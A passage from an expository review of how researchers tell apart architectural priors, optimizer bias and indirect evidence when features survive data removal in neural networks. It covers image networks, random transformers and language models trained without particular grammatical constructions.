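The architecture is harder to separate from the optimizer, because training normally involves both. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separated them by finding networks without training. They repeatedly drew random weights and kept only the networks that correctly classified 16 handwritten digits as zeros or sevens. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new digits. A rule chosen at random from all those that fit the 16 examples would get about half right, so the architecture had a strong and useful prior. Networks trained in the usual way reached 96.3%, which suggests that the optimizer added its own bias.

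An earlier study had found hardly any difference between random and trained networks. Peleg and Hein reproduced that result, with 83.6% for the trained networks, by starting from unusually large weights. Training then almost stopped once the network had fitted the 16 digits. The scale of the weights made no difference to the random networks, because multiplying all the weights in one of their layers by the same positive number doesn't change which answer gets the higher score. The method is too slow to apply directly to large networks or to large training sets, such as a million photographs.

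The training objective can also produce a preference that looks architectural. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. The test used sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

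Transformers trained to predict every word of the statement and the question chose the correct auxiliary about 76% of the time. When the only change was to score just the words of the question, accuracy reached only 60%, even with the best network size tested. Recurrent networks, a family that includes LSTMs, also preferred the correct rule when trained to predict every word, but not when scored only on the question. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether transformers have this preference, and Ahuja and colleagues think the different objectives are the likely reason.

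### Choosing a test

Researchers can test for an architectural prior in several ways. Each of these would give the zebra researcher different information.

| Test | How to apply it to stripes | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the untrained network | Search for a stripe detector among random weights | A prior that has an effect only during training |
| Train on unrelated or structureless data | Train on random static, then search | The data may contain useful structure after all, or training may damage a feature that was there |
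| Keep the data and change the architecture | Train a fully connected network on the same photographs | The two networks may also differ in size or in how well the optimizer works on them |
| Try an unnatural opposite | Rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same random way | The preference may come from the architecture and the optimizer together |

The last test works because a fixed rearrangement of the pixels doesn't remove any information. A fully connected network with random initial weights should learn from the scrambled photographs as easily as from the originals, because the rearrangement only changes which weight goes with which pixel. A convolutional network should do much worse, because its small filters combine neighbouring pixels, which now come from different parts of the photograph. If it learned both versions equally well, those filters could hardly explain its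 success.

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) ran a similar test on single pictures in *Deep Image Prior*. They gave a convolutional network a fixed block of random noise as input and trained its weights from a random start until the output matched one target picture. The network could eventually reproduce almost any picture, but the error fell much faster for a natural photograph than for the same photograph with its pixels shuffled.

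This makes it possible to repair a damaged photograph without learning from any others. The researchers fitted the network to the damaged picture and stopped when it had reproduced most of the scene but not yet the damage. On a standard set of noisy pictures, the best version scored 31.00 on a scale where higher means closer to the clean original. Two established methods that also needed no training scored 31.42 and 30.26. When enlarging small pictures, the network did better than ordinary interpolation but worse than networks trained on large collections.

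The result was influential because many people had assumed that such networks learned what natural pictures look like from large image collections. But it doesn't isolate the architecture, because gradient descent still adjusted the weights and the researchers had to choose when to stop. It also doesn't show that convolution is necessary. *Deep Decoder* (2018) describes an untrained network without convolutions that matched the deep image prior at enlarging pictures and came close to it at filling in missing parts.

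### Face-selective units in random networks

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, by Baek and colleagues, examined AlexNet with random weights. Xu and colleagues found face-selective channels in the same classifier after training without faces. Baek and colleagues showed the untrained network grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, 200 of each, matched for properties such as brightness and contrast. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories (p < 0.001).

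Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this condition. If the units had responded in the same way to all six categories, chance would have produced fewer than 22. The units also responded more strongly to faces from other collections than to non-face images, so their response was not specific to the original pictures. A small classifier trained on these units' responses detected faces almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

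Besides face-selective units, the researchers found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 categories in AlexNet's usual training set, mostly objects with a simple and distinctive layout. Among the units whose preferred images they reconstructed, 772 preferred horns and 465 preferred faces. The architecture therefore seems to favour some visual arrangements, including that of faces.

Baek and colleagues then trained the networks on three sets of pictures. They measured a unit's face selectivity as the difference between its average responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical spread of its responses.

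| Training | Face-selective units counted | Average selectivity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| 500 categories without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| The usual 1,000 categories, some with faces in the pictures | 3,561 | Lower |
| The usual categories and a category of faces | 3,585 | Higher |

Training without faces weakened face selectivity but didn't abolish it. This makes an architectural prior a serious explanation for why selectivity survived in Xu and colleagues' study. But selectivity also fell after training on the usual pictures, which include faces, and rose only when the network had to recognise faces as a category.

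The comparison has two weaknesses. The set without faces had half as many categories as the usual one, so some of the difference between them may not be due to faces. The added faces also came from the study's own pictures, so the gain in the last row may partly reflect familiarity with those pictures.

### Whether selectivity in random weights is the same feature

A unit in a random network can respond to faces without being part of anything that recognises them. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of a feature, which also requires the activation to affect what the network does with the concept. An untrained classifier doesn't do anything meaningful with a face, so its units can't meet that second requirement. At most, the network contains information that a later layer or a probe could use.

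The units Baek and colleagues found also seem to differ from a trained face detector. All the units in a channel share the same filters, but their selectivity varied with position, so the researchers counted each position separately. If a channel detected faces in general, we would expect its units to have more similar selectivity. Some units may respond to a particular arrangement of light and dark in one part of the frame. That arrangement can't be completely rigid, because individual units remained selective when the faces changed moderately in size, position or angle.

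These units responded less to upside-down faces, as face cells in monkeys do. This similarity is limited evidence because a simple template would show the same drop. The researchers had selected the units for their responses to upright faces, and an upside-down face has its light and dark parts in different places.

A study of number selectivity shows the statistical danger more clearly. Other researchers had reported that 9.6% of the units in one layer of a trained image classifier were selective for the number of dots in a picture. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to a randomly initialized copy and found 12.8%. When they used more pictures, the proportion fell sharply in both networks, reaching zero in the trained one.

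Zhang and Wu conclude that the number-selective units resulted from using too few test pictures, but this is probably only part of the explanation. To count as number-selective, a unit's response had to vary significantly with number but not with the style of the dots. With more pictures, even a slight effect of style becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. The count of number-selective units fell to zero, which shows that no unit responded purely to number, but the layer could still contain information about number. The test for faces has no such condition, so using more pictures should not remove units in the same way.

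The zebra researcher could track individual stripe-selective units during training, as well as the overall score, to find out whether a feature in the trained network developed from one that was there at the start. If the same units remained selective throughout, that would support an architectural origin. If the early units lost their selectivity and others gained it, the untrained and trained networks might have little in common beyond their scores.

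### Interpretable features in random transformers

The same problem affects more elaborate ways of finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then ask a language model to describe each feature from text that activates it. To score the description, they check whether a language model can use it to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones.

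Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with several randomized versions:

- the original model before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
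- the same randomization, but with the learned word embeddings left in place (the lists of numbers through which each word enters the model).

The scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. The model's scores fell to about chance.

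That control suggests why random models do so well. A word normally enters the model as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers can preserve much of that regularity. The autoencoder can then find a feature that responds to one word, and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues found that features in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract.

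Suppose a researcher removed all sentences with reflexive pronouns from the training data, retrained a language model, and found a dictionary feature that responded to "themselves". This would not show that the feature had survived the removal, because the autoencoder learns from text that the researcher supplies. If that text includes the pronoun, a transformer with random weights might give the same result. A zebra probe has a similar problem, because it has to learn from pictures of zebras.

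An untrained baseline would expose the problem, but the choice of baseline matters. In some measurements, a model with random weights was closer to the trained model when those weights matched the trained ones in size than when they were left as originally initialized. A researcher who used only the original untrained version might therefore underestimate what random weights can do. Keeping the learned embeddings would risk an overestimate, because they already contain information from the training text.

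Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. An untrained baseline can also support a finding. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected parts of a partly trained transformer and found one subnetwork that followed the correct rule for forming questions and another that moved the first auxiliary. The same search failed in random networks, so the search itself probably didn't create the two rules.

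### Learning what another architecture has built in

A low score in the untrained network shows that training was necessary, but not which data were needed. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, investigated this using three properties of newborn animals' visual systems: early stages respond to edges, later stages respond to shapes, and receptive fields grow from stage to stage. Even before training, convolutional networks have growing receptive fields and some sensitivity to edges.

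The researchers used vision transformers with four to six layers. These networks can combine information from anywhere in the image at every layer, so their architecture doesn't force receptive fields to start small and grow. The researchers trained them on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, which are bursts of spontaneous activity that spread across the retina before birth. The images were in the order the waves moved. The training objective rewarded a network for giving similar activations to images less than a third of a second apart and different activations to images further apart.

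They tested each network before and after training:

- **Edges:** They showed it lines at ten angles and checked whether its activations became less alike as the angles moved further apart.
- **Shapes:** They showed it objects in four shapes and four colours, and checked whether it grouped them by shape or by colour.
- **Receptive fields:** They calculated how strongly each pixel affected the units at the centre of each layer.

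The untrained transformers lacked all three properties. They grouped objects by colour, and their receptive fields hardly grew across layers. After training on the waves, the early layers were sensitive to edges and the later layers to shape, and the receptive fields grew from layer to layer. All three properties were stronger in networks trained on more images.

One architecture can therefore learn a feature that comes built into another. Finding edge detectors in an untrained convolutional network doesn't show that every visual system needs them built in. A convolutional network's growing receptive fields follow from its wiring, so the transformers' success doesn't show that the convolutional network learned them. The transformers also became sensitive to the shapes of objects, although the waves they saw contained no objects.

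Pandey and colleagues describe transformers as generic learners with no built-in assumptions specific to vision. This is slightly too strong for the learner as a whole, because the researchers cut each image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels, which keeps neighbouring pixels together, and the training objective assumes that images close in time should have similar representations.

To test how much depended on that objective, the researchers ran a control experiment in which they trained new networks and shuffled the order of the images after every pass through the data. These networks resembled the untrained ones on all three tests. The new networks and the original trained ones had seen the same images, so neither the images alone nor the amount of training can explain the difference between them.

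Pandey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other learners, including convolutional networks, developed edge detectors from still images of retinal waves, so the result doesn't mean that such images contain nothing useful about edges. The transformers needed the images in order because their objective rewarded them for treating images close together in time as similar. Shuffling the order made those images unrelated, which left the networks little to learn from.

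## What indirect generalization is and how to test for it

A network can generalize from indirect evidence because all its training examples adjust the same weights, so training on one example can change its response to another. For example, it can build a stripe detector from images of tigers and striped shirts.

Suppose a unit receives two inputs from the layer below, one for stripes and one for orange fur, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. A tiger produces the inputs (1, 1), a zebra (1, 0) and a horse (0, 0). Both weights start at 0. A training step that raises the response to a tiger adds, say, 0.1 to each weight, because both inputs were active. The unit now gives 0.2 for the tiger, 0.1 for the zebra and 0 for the horse, so it distinguishes zebras from horses although it was never trained on a zebra.

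The same calculation works for a whole network. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Let q be the gradient of some quantity we care about, such as the response to a zebra. A small training step of size η changes that quantity by about −η q·g. The change is zero if the loss and the quantity depend on entirely different weights. For example, if the layer below had one input for tigers and a separate one for zebras, training on the tiger would not have changed the unit's response to zebras.

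### Shared structure inside language models

Indirect generalization is therefore more plausible if a model uses one internal representation for several kinds of example. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for such a representation in sentences where a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person he liked, so nothing follows the verb. In "I know that the man liked him", the object, "him", is in its usual place after the verb. Linguists largely agree that questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked" share this kind of dependency.

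The researchers ran a model on a sentence with the displaced phrase and on a matching sentence without it, and recorded the activations at the same point in each. Call these s and b. They then trained a direction a, of length one, so that replacing b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

would make the model continue the second sentence as if it were the first, with a full stop instead of "him". The formula changes only the part of b that lies along a. The model's weights stayed fixed. If a direction learned from one construction also works in another, the two constructions use the same part of the activations.

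They tried this on seven constructions in models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. Directions learned from six of the constructions also worked on the seventh, and the effects in simple sentences were significantly larger than those on two control tasks. One control involved the same choice between a full stop and "him" but had no displaced phrase, so a direction that only made full stops more likely would have worked there too.

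Rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned on other constructions, while frequent ones were somewhat better sources. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees rare constructions too seldom to develop separate mechanisms for them, so it reuses the mechanisms for common ones. Because the models had seen all seven constructions in training, the experiment shows that the constructions share a mechanism, but not that training on one built the mechanism for another.

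In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and followed it through training on up to 100 million tokens. The two constructions they compared were questions and sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", which are very rare in speech to children. They measured how far the intervention shifted the odds towards the new continuation, on a logarithmic scale. The effect was close to zero after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. After 100 million, it was about 10 within each construction, 7.8 when transferred from the rare construction to questions, and 6.2 when transferred from questions to the rare construction.

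They had expected the frequent construction to transfer better, and the difference disappeared with further training. Their results also depended on whether the displaced phrases were of the same type (people or things), so the shared mechanism isn't fully general. Desai and Nair also describe an earlier retraining experiment in which adding examples of one such construction to LSTMs' training text did not improve performance on others. Finding some shared structure in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that more training on one construction will help with the rest.

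A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so if a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the model tends to compute it at other positions too, even where it doesn't help. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing and investigate how it arises during training.

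To measure it, they chose one position in the text and split the training signal into three parts: one from predicting the next token there, one from later predictions that use information from that position, and one that doesn't pass through that position's activations, which measures circuit sharing.

They then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal, but probes could still recover their contents, though less reliably. For these squares, the estimated contribution of predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The contribution of circuit sharing was clearly positive, with an interval from 2.9 to 9.9.

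This study shows that training can build a feature where it isn't needed, because the same weights are also used where the feature is needed. It isn't a rearing study, since the squares were present in the training games.

### The second removal

To find out whether a surviving feature came from indirect evidence, a researcher can delete that evidence as well and retrain. Let I be the examples in R that she suspects, and let C be an equally large control group drawn from the rest of R. She trains one network on R without I and another on R without C, and calculates

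extra drop = s(A, R∖C) − s(A, R∖I),

where R∖I means R with I taken out.

Suppose the zebra network scores 0.93 after the first deletion. The researcher then also deletes 30,000 photographs of tigers, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings, and the score falls to 0.70, not far above the untrained network's 0.62. Deleting 30,000 random photographs instead leaves the score at 0.92, so deleting the striped things lowers it by an extra 0.22. That would be good evidence that the network had built its detector mostly from other striped things.

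The control should resemble I in everything but the suspected information. Tiger photographs also show large furry animals outdoors, and a network that has seen fewer of those may be worse at animals in general. Deleting photographs of lions and plain shirts would therefore be a better control than deleting random ones.

### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald ran a language experiment of this kind on phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English normally puts the number before the adjective ("five beautiful days") and doesn't use "a" with a plural noun, so these phrases break two rules. They are also rare. The researchers found 2,448 of them among the 11.5 million utterances of a 100-million-word training text.

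They tested their models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each sentence, the model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each without the article, the adjective or the number. A model that guessed would succeed 6.25% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The score for a phrase C was

(1/|C|) log [p(C | preceding words) / u(C)],

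where |C| is the phrase's length, p is the model's probability and u is the probability that the phrase would have if words occurred independently at their usual frequencies. Dividing by u reduces the effect of any change in how common the individual words are after a deletion.

Models trained on the full text got about 70% right, and models trained with all 2,448 instances removed still got 47%. Models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it got 0%, so the success didn't come from short word sequences alone.

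The researchers next replaced the instances with scrambled versions, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these scored 37% on the scrambled pattern, while other models scored 47% on the real pattern without ever seeing it. The rest of the English in the training data apparently helps models learn the real pattern but not the scrambled one. An architecture that favoured the real word order could in principle produce the same difference, although it is hard to see why an untrained transformer would have such a preference.

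A few missed instances might also explain the 47%. To check this, Misra and Mahowald assumed that their filter had missed as many as 300, and replaced 300 real phrases with scrambled ones. If 300 examples were enough to teach a pattern, the models should have learned the scrambled one and done worse on the real one, but the results hardly changed.

They then looked for the indirect evidence. In each experiment below, they deleted something else along with the 2,448 instances, and repeated other text so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

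| What they also held out | Example | Utterances | Effect on the score for the missing construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same word order after another determiner | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| Those phrases, and plural measures treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
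| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text without any of these patterns | | 571,874 | Smaller than the large drops |

Removing utterances that treat a plural measure as singular, such as "a few days is all we need", made unseen instances 36.5% less likely on average. The random deletion removed about nine times as many utterances but reduced the likelihood less, so losing data can't explain the drop.

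This is strong evidence that the models had learned partly from those phrases. The drop from balancing adjectives and numbers is harder to interpret, because it also appeared in the simple models that use only the three preceding words. Balancing may have worked mainly by changing which words usually follow "a". The control for the measure phrases could also have been closer, because deleting "a few days" removes some of a model's examples of words like "days", whereas a random deletion mostly removes other words.

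The same deletions had much smaller effects when the 2,448 instances stayed in the text. Direct evidence could largely make up for the loss of the related phrases, so a researcher who tests indirect evidence without first removing the direct evidence may underestimate the effect of the indirect evidence.

### Searching without a hypothesis

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases mattered. Dai and colleagues instead ranked every sentence in their training text with an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one example were missing. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model once for each of 2.4 million sentences. The influence function replaces all that retraining with an approximation:

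f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

- θ̂ is the full list of weights after training, and θ̂₋ᵢ is the list after training without sentence i.
- f is the quantity to explain. Here it is a loss that is high when the model prefers ungrammatical sentences.
- N is the number of training sentences.
- gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on sentence i, and q is the gradient of f. The raised T indicates that the product is a single number.
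- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

At the end of training, the pulls of all the sentences on the weights cancel out. Leaving out sentence i removes its pull, which is proportional to gᵢ/N, so the weights settle somewhere else. They move far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and only a little where it rises steeply, and H⁻¹ accounts for this difference. Multiplying the movement by q gives the change in f.

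Suppose the model has a single weight, with gᵢ = 0.8, H = 4, q = 2 and N = 1,000. The weight moves by 0.8 / (4 × 1,000) = 0.0002, so f rises by 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004. A positive result means the model would do worse without the sentence.

The researchers couldn't use accuracy for f, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged. For a minimal pair with margin m, they used −log[1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)]. This is 0.69 when the model favors neither member of the pair (m = 0) and 0.05 when m = 3, so the pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right count most.

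The Hessian of their model would have had about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so they approximated it. They also divided each sentence's score by a measure of its gradient's size, which kept sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. The formula assumes a simpler kind of loss than a neural network has, and they used the scores only to rank sentences, not to predict the effect of deleting them.

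They set aside the sentences that matched Patil and colleagues' filters, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained without them. Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than it did after a matched random deletion, with a median of about 12 across the 15 phenomena. They averaged each figure over five models and tested on minimal pairs that they hadn't used for the ranking.

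As a further control, they deleted the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary was most similar to the test pairs. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Test | Random sentences removed | Similar vocabulary removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The *dress* / *dresses* crumples" | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| "Carl cures *those* / *that* horses" | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie *suffer* / *suffers*" | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
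| Reflexives after a relative clause | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "It's herself who *Karen criticized* / *criticized Karen*" | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Similar vocabulary therefore mattered little in most cases. The influential sentences resembled the tests more in structure. For reflexives after a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive that agrees with the main noun of a long subject, but no relative clause.

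Dai and colleagues split each filter into its structural conditions and calculated the share of them that each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this comparison was informative, the influential sentences met a share 1.3 to 62 times as large as random sentences did, with a median of 4.7. In vocabulary, they were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test pairs as random sentences were. Phenomena from the same grammatical category also shared 11.7% of their influential sentences on average, compared with 5.8% for those from different categories. We would expect this greater overlap if the model used some of the same internal mechanisms for related phenomena.

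The largest drops are weaker evidence than they look. A model that had merely forgotten the rule about "herself" should score around 50%, but these models scored 6.3%, so they almost always preferred the wrong sentence. Deleting the sentences that push a model hardest towards the right answer leaves a text that pushes it towards the wrong one, which could lower the score even if the model had never learned a rule. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the models barely knew, the deletion may only have shifted preferences tied to the sentence templates in the test.

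Some of the "indirect" evidence was also fairly direct. The filter for agreement between "those" and a noun looks for 450 nouns that occur in the tests. "Products" isn't one of them, so a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect evidence, although it shows the same agreement with a different noun. Nobody has counted how many of the influential sentences are like this, or how many others the filters missed by mistake.

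The choice of 60,000 sentences was somewhat arbitrary, though deleting only 20,000 still had an effect for both phenomena tested at that size. A stricter experiment would remove the direct evidence first, train a model, rank the remaining sentences by their influence on that model, and then retrain without the highest-ranked ones.

### When the evidence runs through the whole language

Sometimes researchers can't delete the suspected evidence from the training data, because nearly every sentence contains some of it. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. A model could learn this preference from sentences with "give" and similar verbs, or from a general tendency in English to put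 short phrases before long ones.

The researchers first removed or altered the sentences with such verbs. Then they took a text in which no verb was followed by two such phrases, and reordered the parts of every sentence by length. The numbers below measure how strongly length affected the trained models' choices. A negative number means the models preferred the shorter phrase first.

| Training text | Effect of length |
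|---|---|
| Unaltered | −0.174 |
| Each sentence of this type appears in both forms | −0.081 |
| Each appears only in the form the speaker did not choose | −0.012 (not significant) |
| None of this type | −0.048 |
| No verb followed by two such phrases | −0.056 |
| The same, rearranged with short parts first | −0.064 |
| The same, in random order | −0.017 (not significant) |
| The same, with long parts first | +0.010 (not significant) |
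| The same, with long parts first and the main word of each phrase last | +0.055 |

The preference survived the removal of all the direct evidence, though much weakened. It then changed with the order of the remaining text, and reversed in the last condition. This makes a strong case for indirect generalization, because the architecture was the same every time. If the architecture alone favoured short phrases, the preference should also have appeared after training on randomly ordered text, but the researchers found no significant effect there.

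The models trained with long parts first predicted their own kind of text better than the random-order models did, yet showed less of the usual preference. This difference is hard to explain by saying that models learn less from such strange text. Yao and colleagues also estimated that about 2,250 relevant sentences had escaped their filter, and added roughly as many with the opposite order to cancel them out.

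Removing the direct evidence eliminated about 70% of the preference by the figures in the table, but the simple correlation between length and the model's choice weakened by less than half, from −0.43 to −0.24.

### Evidence that should count against a sentence

Shared representations can also make a model generalize where it shouldn't. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh" made the incorrect "Mom laughed the baby" more probable, although some linguists expect such sentences to be evidence against it. Verbs such as "boil" occur in both constructions, so a model could learn that the two are related and extend the relation to "laugh".

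To look for indirect generalization, researchers tested a model immediately before and after each training step that included a sentence with a phrase like "made me laugh". If such a sentence counted against "laughed me", the step should make the first construction more probable and the second less. Instead, the probabilities of the two usually rose or fell together.

When Wang and colleagues removed these roundabout sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, they did find some of the expected effect, because the incorrect sentences became slightly more probable than after an equally large deletion of other sentences. The researchers suggest that this larger deletion also removed the evidence that the two constructions are related. That can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results when they left the sentences with verbs like "boil" in place.

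The results for single verbs also rest on little data. The text contained only 15 roundabout sentences with "smile" and 31 with "sneeze", compared with 1,295 for "go". Such small deletions don't justify concluding that transformers can't use negative evidence, especially as the researchers tested only one architecture on one collection of conversations.

### When a second removal changes little

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) carried out a second removal in *Unpacking Let Alone*, and it had surprisingly little effect. They studied sentences like "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate". "Let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in their training text of about 100 million words. It normally needs a negative context and, unlike "and", can't join two complete clauses.

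Each test compared "let alone" with "and". To pass, the model had to score a change, such as removing the "not", as worse with "let alone" than with "and". It had to do this for both orders of the two colours, so chance was 25%.

| Removed from the training text | Needs a negative context | Can't join full clauses | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 88.1% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 91.9% | 97.6% | 9.3% |
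| Those phrases, "more than" and "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 11.2% |
| Every sentence with "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Every sentence with "let" or "alone" | 62.9% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The test of meaning checked whether the model understood which crate was heavier. The models failed it even when trained on all the data, while the much larger GPT-4.1 got 94% on a version of the same test. Because the models had never learned the meaning, their low scores don't show that it was lost. The scores also limit what we can conclude from the other tests, since a model can learn where "let alone" may appear without learning what it means.

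Removing "let alone", its closest relatives and about 70,000 sentences with simple comparisons from the training text did not eliminate the models' knowledge of the form. This result has several possible explanations. The researchers may have removed the wrong evidence, as Misra and Mahowald apparently did when they removed phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" with little effect. The remaining text may contain other evidence that is enough by itself. Or the architecture may be enough, whatever related evidence the text contains.

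The last explanation is unlikely for "let alone", since an untrained transformer contains no information about how two particular English words behave together. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what they had learned about "let" and "alone" separately. The sharp drops after removing those words fit this idea but may only reflect the missing vocabulary, as with the reflexive pronouns earlier.

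The test itself may partly explain the high scores. Models that had never seen either word still got 62.9% on the need for a negative context, far above the supposed chance level of 25%. The researchers suspect that "and" is slightly less natural in negative sentences, which would help a model pass without knowing anything about "let alone". The 84.9% after the second removal should therefore be compared with about 63%.

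Redundant evidence is easy to miss, because deleting each source separately may have no effect. Suppose the zebra network scores 0.92 without tigers and 0.92 without striped shirts, but 0.70 without either. Someone who tried only the first two deletions would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Dai and colleagues point out that influence functions have the same weakness, because they score one sentence at a time.

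Ten suspected sources can be deleted in 1,024 combinations. Deleting all ten and then restoring them one at a time takes far fewer tests. If the detector returns when only the tigers are restored, the tigers are sufficient to produce it, even though deleting only the tigers made no difference. If the detector still develops with all ten deleted, either the researcher has overlooked a source or the architecture itself may be responsible and is worth testing.

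## Why the two explanations often need each other

A surviving feature usually depends on both the learner and the related data. A network trained on images of tigers can't extend what it learned to zebras unless it has a built-in tendency to treat the two alike. That tendency helps little if the training data contain nothing like a tiger. The exceptions are features the untrained network already has, such as a convolutional network's crude edge detectors.

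### Why related examples are never enough

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two rules imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Everyone expects those to be green, but the evidence alone gives no reason to expect green rather than blue.

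A rearing study creates the same situation on purpose. After the researcher deletes the zebra photographs, two possible detectors fit the remaining photographs equally well. One responds to every striped coat, and the other to every striped coat except those on animals shaped like horses. They differ only on the deleted photographs. If the retrained network ends up with the first detector, something in the learner must have favoured it.

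The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point about learning machines in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Suppose pictures differ only in whether the animal is striped, whether it is orange, and whether it is shaped like a horse or a cat. That makes eight kinds of picture. A rule specifies whether the detector should respond to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training data cover six of the eight kinds, four rules fit the data. If zebras are one of the missing kinds, two of those four rules respond to zebras and two don't. A learner that considers every rule equally good can only guess about zebras, and more pictures of the six kinds it has already seen wouldn't help.

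The bias that a learner needs can be modest. The unit described earlier, which adds its inputs for stripes and orange fur, generalizes from tigers to zebras because it gives stripes the same weight on any animal, a bias that isn't specific to zebras. Biases can also differ in content. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". A learner biased towards shape will take the word to mean "triangle", and one biased towards colour will take it to mean "blue object".

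### Why nobody can divide the credit

There may be no answer to how much of a surviving feature comes from the learner and how much from the data. For example, suppose two learners each train with and without some related data, then take a test on which guessing would score 50%.

| | With the related data | Without the related data |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Learner 2 | 50% | 50% |

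Learner 1 scores 40 points above chance with the related data. Removing the data eliminates the whole gain, and so does replacing learner 1 with learner 2. If we credit each factor with the gain lost by removing or replacing it, the data and the learner each get 100% of the credit. These shares add up to 200% because neither the data nor learner 1 produces any gain without the other.

A statistician could still calculate shares by dividing the variation among the four scores into parts. The usual method assigns a third to the learner, a third to the data and a third to their combination. But those shares depend on which networks the researcher chose to train. All the variation would come from the data if she had used only learner 1, and from the learner if she had given every network the related data.

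The biologist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in 1974. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall each built.

Dividing the credit into shares would make sense if the two effects added up. Suppose learner 1 scored 90% with the related data and 70% without it, while learner 2 scored 70% and 50%. The related data would then add 20 points to either learner's score, and learner 1 would score 20 points higher than learner 2 with either set of data. An experiment can show whether the effects add up only if it tests both learners with both sets of data. A rearing study that changes only the data tests just one learner, so it can't show this.

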